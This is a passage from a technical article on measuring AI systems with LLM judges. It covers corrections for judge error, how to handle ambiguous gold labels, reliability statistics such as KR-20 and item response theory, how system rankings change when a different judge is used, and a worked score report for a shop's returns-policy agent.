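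J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction therefore put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

PPI++, the last method in the table, starts from the human labels:

θ = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate in the sample)

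The method chooses the weight λ to reduce variance, so it gives a bad judge little weight instead of magnifying its errors. Here it got the order right but tripled Gemma's lead. Because J was so low, the estimate for Gemma depended almost entirely on the calibration questions, and Gemma probably did better on those than on the rest.

Testing whether the judge's J differs between two models can miss the problem. On mathematics questions, Gemma's true score was 0.3 points higher than the other model's. The judge's J did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when either looks bad.

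Some of the judge's apparent errors may be correct judgments. The judge was asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, but the gold label recorded only whether the model chose the correct option. A judge that follows the prompt and rejects a lucky guess is therefore marked wrong. Even on questions with one correct answer, a low J can mean that the judge and the gold label measure different things.

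### Labels that ambiguous items lack

Sensitivity and specificity are defined only if every calibration item truly passes or fails. The 20 disputed refusals have no true verdict until someone settles the meaning of "unused". Suppose the judge judges all 80 clear replies correctly and passes all 20 refusals, for an observed rate of 90%.

If the labelers take "unused" to mean never worn, the judge has made no errors and the corrected rate is 90%. If they take it to mean free of visible wear, the judge has wrongly passed 20 of 30 failing replies, so its specificity is 1/3 and the corrected rate is (0.90 + 0.33 − 1) / 0.33, or 70%. Each rate is correct for the reading behind its labels, so readers can't interpret a corrected rate unless the evaluator also reports which reading the labelers used.

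*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if careless labelers mislabel some calibration items, the estimated sensitivity measures how often the judge agrees with the labelers, not how often it is correct. The paper shows how to correct for this when the labelers' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the judge's. The correction doesn't help much with ambiguous items, because an error rate presupposes a correct answer, and people and judges may well favor the same reading of a vague word.

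Methods that need no gold labels have the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) discusses latent class models, which treat the true category as hidden and infer it from repeated judgments. If every rater takes "unused" to mean never worn, such a model would count them all as accurate.

It seems best to apply the correction only to items that people agree have one correct verdict, and to score ambiguous items separately under each reading.

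### Reliability statistics from testing theory

Gold labels are expensive, so some researchers use statistics that don't need them, as educational testing has long done. Classical test theory treats an exam score as a true score plus random error. It defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores, which is similar to the intraclass correlation.

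A common estimate for questions marked right or wrong is KR-20, which needs only one sitting of the exam:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²]

Here K is the number of questions, pⱼ is the share of students who get question j right, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is high if students who do well on one question tend to do well on the others. To apply it to an LLM judge, evaluators treat the scored outputs as the students and the rubric's criteria as the questions.

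Choi and colleagues use a more elaborate method, item response theory, in their test of small changes to judges' prompts. They model the probability that a judge with prompt version v gives output i a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵥ(qᵢ − βᵥₖ)))

In this formula, qᵢ is the output's quality according to the judge, αᵥ is how sharply the judge separates good outputs from bad ones when given that prompt, and βᵥₖ is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring k or higher.

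The attraction of this model is that it separates the prompt from the outputs. An ordinary average could change because the outputs are worse or because the wording made the judge stricter. Here every version of the prompt shares the same qᵢ, so the effects of wording appear in α and β. Choi and colleagues derive two checks from the model:

- **Prompt consistency** measures how much the spread of quality among outputs with the same score varies between prompt versions. They accept a coefficient of variation of up to 0.10.
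- **Marginal reliability** is the variance of the quality estimates divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept 0.70 or more.

The two checks can find different faults. When judges rated generated images, they separated the images clearly (marginal reliability was 0.80 to 0.96), but small changes in wording affected the results (the coefficient of variation was 0.16 to 1.32). Choi and colleagues report in their conference slides that more detailed instructions cut GPT-4o's average coefficient on chatbot dialogues from 0.23 to 0.12 but made little difference to GPT-4o mini's.

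Marginal reliability is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues take a low value as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. But all seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether dialogue replies were understandable, which suggests a problem with the task rather than the models. Most of the replies may have been understandable, leaving little variation to detect. On three other criteria, the same judges' average rose from about 0.80 to 0.93 when a five-point scale replaced a three-point one. A high value also doesn't show that judges agree with people, since the judges' image ratings had high marginal reliability but almost no correlation with people's ratings.

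Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, raises the general objection that such statistics describe the test set as much as the judge. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that were definitely present or absent by design. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each point and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free labels, so a perfect scorer would have received nearly the same value as the judge.

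The close match was partly luck. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the points, and if those errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. But they tended to occur in the same answers, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left after exclusions, the two values could also plausibly have differed by as much as 0.07 in either direction.

In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 depended on how much the answers varied in completeness, even when the judge's error rate was held at 4.72%. It ranged from 0.01 when all the answers were about equally complete to 0.68 when they varied widely. KR-20 was also nearly the same for a judge that was wrong on 10% of points (0.451) as for one that was wrong on 20% but graded a more varied set of answers (0.457).

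Two other statistics are easy to mistake for accuracy. The dependability index, which compares average squared distances from the pass mark, was between 0.52 and 0.74, although 90% to 96% of the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and estimates whether a pass would still be a pass with a different sample. It was only 0.75 to 0.85 even for the error-free labels.

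Zhu recommends matching the statistic to the question. The table below adapts Zhu's list and adds rows for the corrected pass rate and reruns.

| Question | Statistic | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What share of outputs pass? | Corrected pass rate | Gold labels for a sample |
| How often are the judge's pass-or-fail decisions correct? | Accuracy | Gold labels |
| Which mistakes does the judge make, and on which criteria? | Rates of false passes and false fails for each criterion | Gold labels |
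| Do the verdicts depend on how the prompt is worded? | Variance between wordings, or prompt consistency | Several wordings |
| Does the judge repeat its verdicts? | Agreement between reruns | Several runs |
| Do the criteria rank the outputs consistently? | KR-20 | One run |
| Would a pass survive a different set of criteria? | Livingston–Lewis accuracy | One run |

An evaluator with some gold labels can also calculate any of these coefficients on the labels themselves to see what a perfect scorer would get on the same outputs. Zhu accepts that Choi and colleagues come closer than most to measuring the judge, because they vary the prompt, but their reliability figure still depends on how much the outputs differ.

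Three of the questions need gold labels, and for ambiguous items the answers hold only for the interpretation those labels are based on. Testing several wordings requires no gold labels, but it shows only whether the judge is consistent across them. Zhu estimates that three wordings would be too few for a precise answer.

### Rankings that depend on the judge

Evaluators often care less about a system's exact score than about which system is best. Judges can be stricter with some systems than with others, which can change the ranking. If a judge were equally strict with every system, its errors would mostly not affect the ranking.

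Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 open-ended questions about AI research. Three AI research agents wrote reports, and the judges checked them against 931 yes-or-no criteria written by AI researchers. The table shows the average share of criteria each agent met, weighted by importance, alongside the benchmark's original results.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Original (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
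|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | 70.3% |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 44.1% |

All three judges put Grok3 last. The two newer judges put Gemini first, while the original evaluation had OpenAI ahead by a point. Gemini's lead was 7.3 points and statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003), but 3.9 points and not significant with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). The intervals for these estimates overlap, so the two judges may not disagree about the lead. Still, whether a paper reported a winner or a tie would have depended on which of the two it used.

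The gaps between agents changed more than their order did. Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient than Claude overall, but it raised OpenAI's score by 15 points and Grok3's by only 4. This widened OpenAI's lead over Grok3 from 4 points with Claude to 15 with Gemini 3 Flash. Without gold labels, there is no way to tell which lead is closer to the truth. Gemini 3 Flash gave its own developer's agent a smaller lead than Claude did, so it did not seem to favor that agent.

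The two judges ranked all three agents in the same order on only 15 of 65 questions, while random rankings would match on about 11. They gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria (a kappa of 0.53). They disagreed on 28% of criteria that required critical analysis, such as weighing a method's strengths and limitations, but on only about 15% of those that required a list. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from criteria that are open to interpretation.

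Switching to a better judge may not solve the problem, because there may not be one that is better at everything. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested ten judges on four sets of human-labeled judgments. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on two of them, and MiniMax-M2.7 and mimo-v2-pro each led on one. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to one about 19 times larger raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, but lowered it from 78% to 77% on another set, PandaLM.

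The better judges were less biased, but they still had some bias. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two responses swapped places. Taking five votes instead of one from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy by only two points.

Yang and colleagues also found that, in a test where two judges debated each verdict, their code had counted unreadable first answers as votes for response A. Some pairs of judges became about 30 points more accurate after debating, but the researchers had not saved the raw answers, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

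The way unreadable outputs are counted can change a score a great deal. With a pass mark of five points, Zhu's judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of the answers it scored, but on only 79.5% of all 210 answers if the 30 unreadable outputs count as errors. A score report should therefore name the judge and its version, give the number of unreadable outputs, and explain how it handled them. If the report ranks systems, it should also include a second judge's results.

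### A worked score report

Suppose an evaluator wants to use 1,000 replies to report how often a shop's agent follows the returns policy. The judge can label each reply "follows policy", "breaks policy", "cannot assess" or "depends on the policy". People check every reply labelled "depends on the policy", and they also label a sample of the replies that the judge passed or failed. Any ambiguous replies they find in that sample are ones the judge missed.

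| Part of the test set | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One correct verdict | 800 | 67% follow the policy (95% interval 60% to 74%) |
| Depends on the meaning of "unused" | 150 | The agent refused 105 refunds and paid 45 |
| Cannot assess | 50 | No verdict, because the photograph is missing |

The first row uses the correction from the earlier example. The judge passed 560 of the 800 replies, or 70%. Its sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 come from 200 human labels. The abstention rate is 5%.

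The 150 ambiguous replies all concern products that a customer tried once and that show no wear. The shop's records show whether the agent paid each refund, so these replies can be scored without a judge once "unused" is defined. The next table gives the overall result under three readings of the policy. The last column gives lower and upper bounds because of the 50 unscored replies.

| Reading of the policy | Ambiguous replies that pass | Pass rate on 950 scored replies | Pass rate on all 1,000 replies |
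|---|---|---|---|
| "Unused" means never worn, and the agent must refuse used items | 105 | 67% | 64% to 69% |
| "Unused" means free of visible wear, and the agent must refund unused items | 45 | 61% | 58% to 63% |
| The agent may refund or refuse items that a customer has tried once | 150 | 72% | 68% to 73% |

Uncertainty about the 800 clear replies could shift each figure by about six points in either direction. It would move all three rows together, so the differences between rows are much more certain than the figures themselves. Choosing "never worn" over "free of visible wear" adds 60 passes, whatever the judge's error rates are.

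The choice of reading can also change which of two agents scores higher. A second agent that follows the policy in 64% of the clear cases and pays 120 of the 150 disputed refunds would score ten points lower than the first under "never worn" but six points higher under "free of visible wear".

If the judge had been forced to pass or fail every reply, it might have passed the same 560 clear replies, the 105 refusals, and 35 of the 50 replies with no photograph. The evaluator would then have reported a pass rate of 70%, which is higher than the estimate under either definition of "unused", even if all 50 unscored replies deserved to pass.
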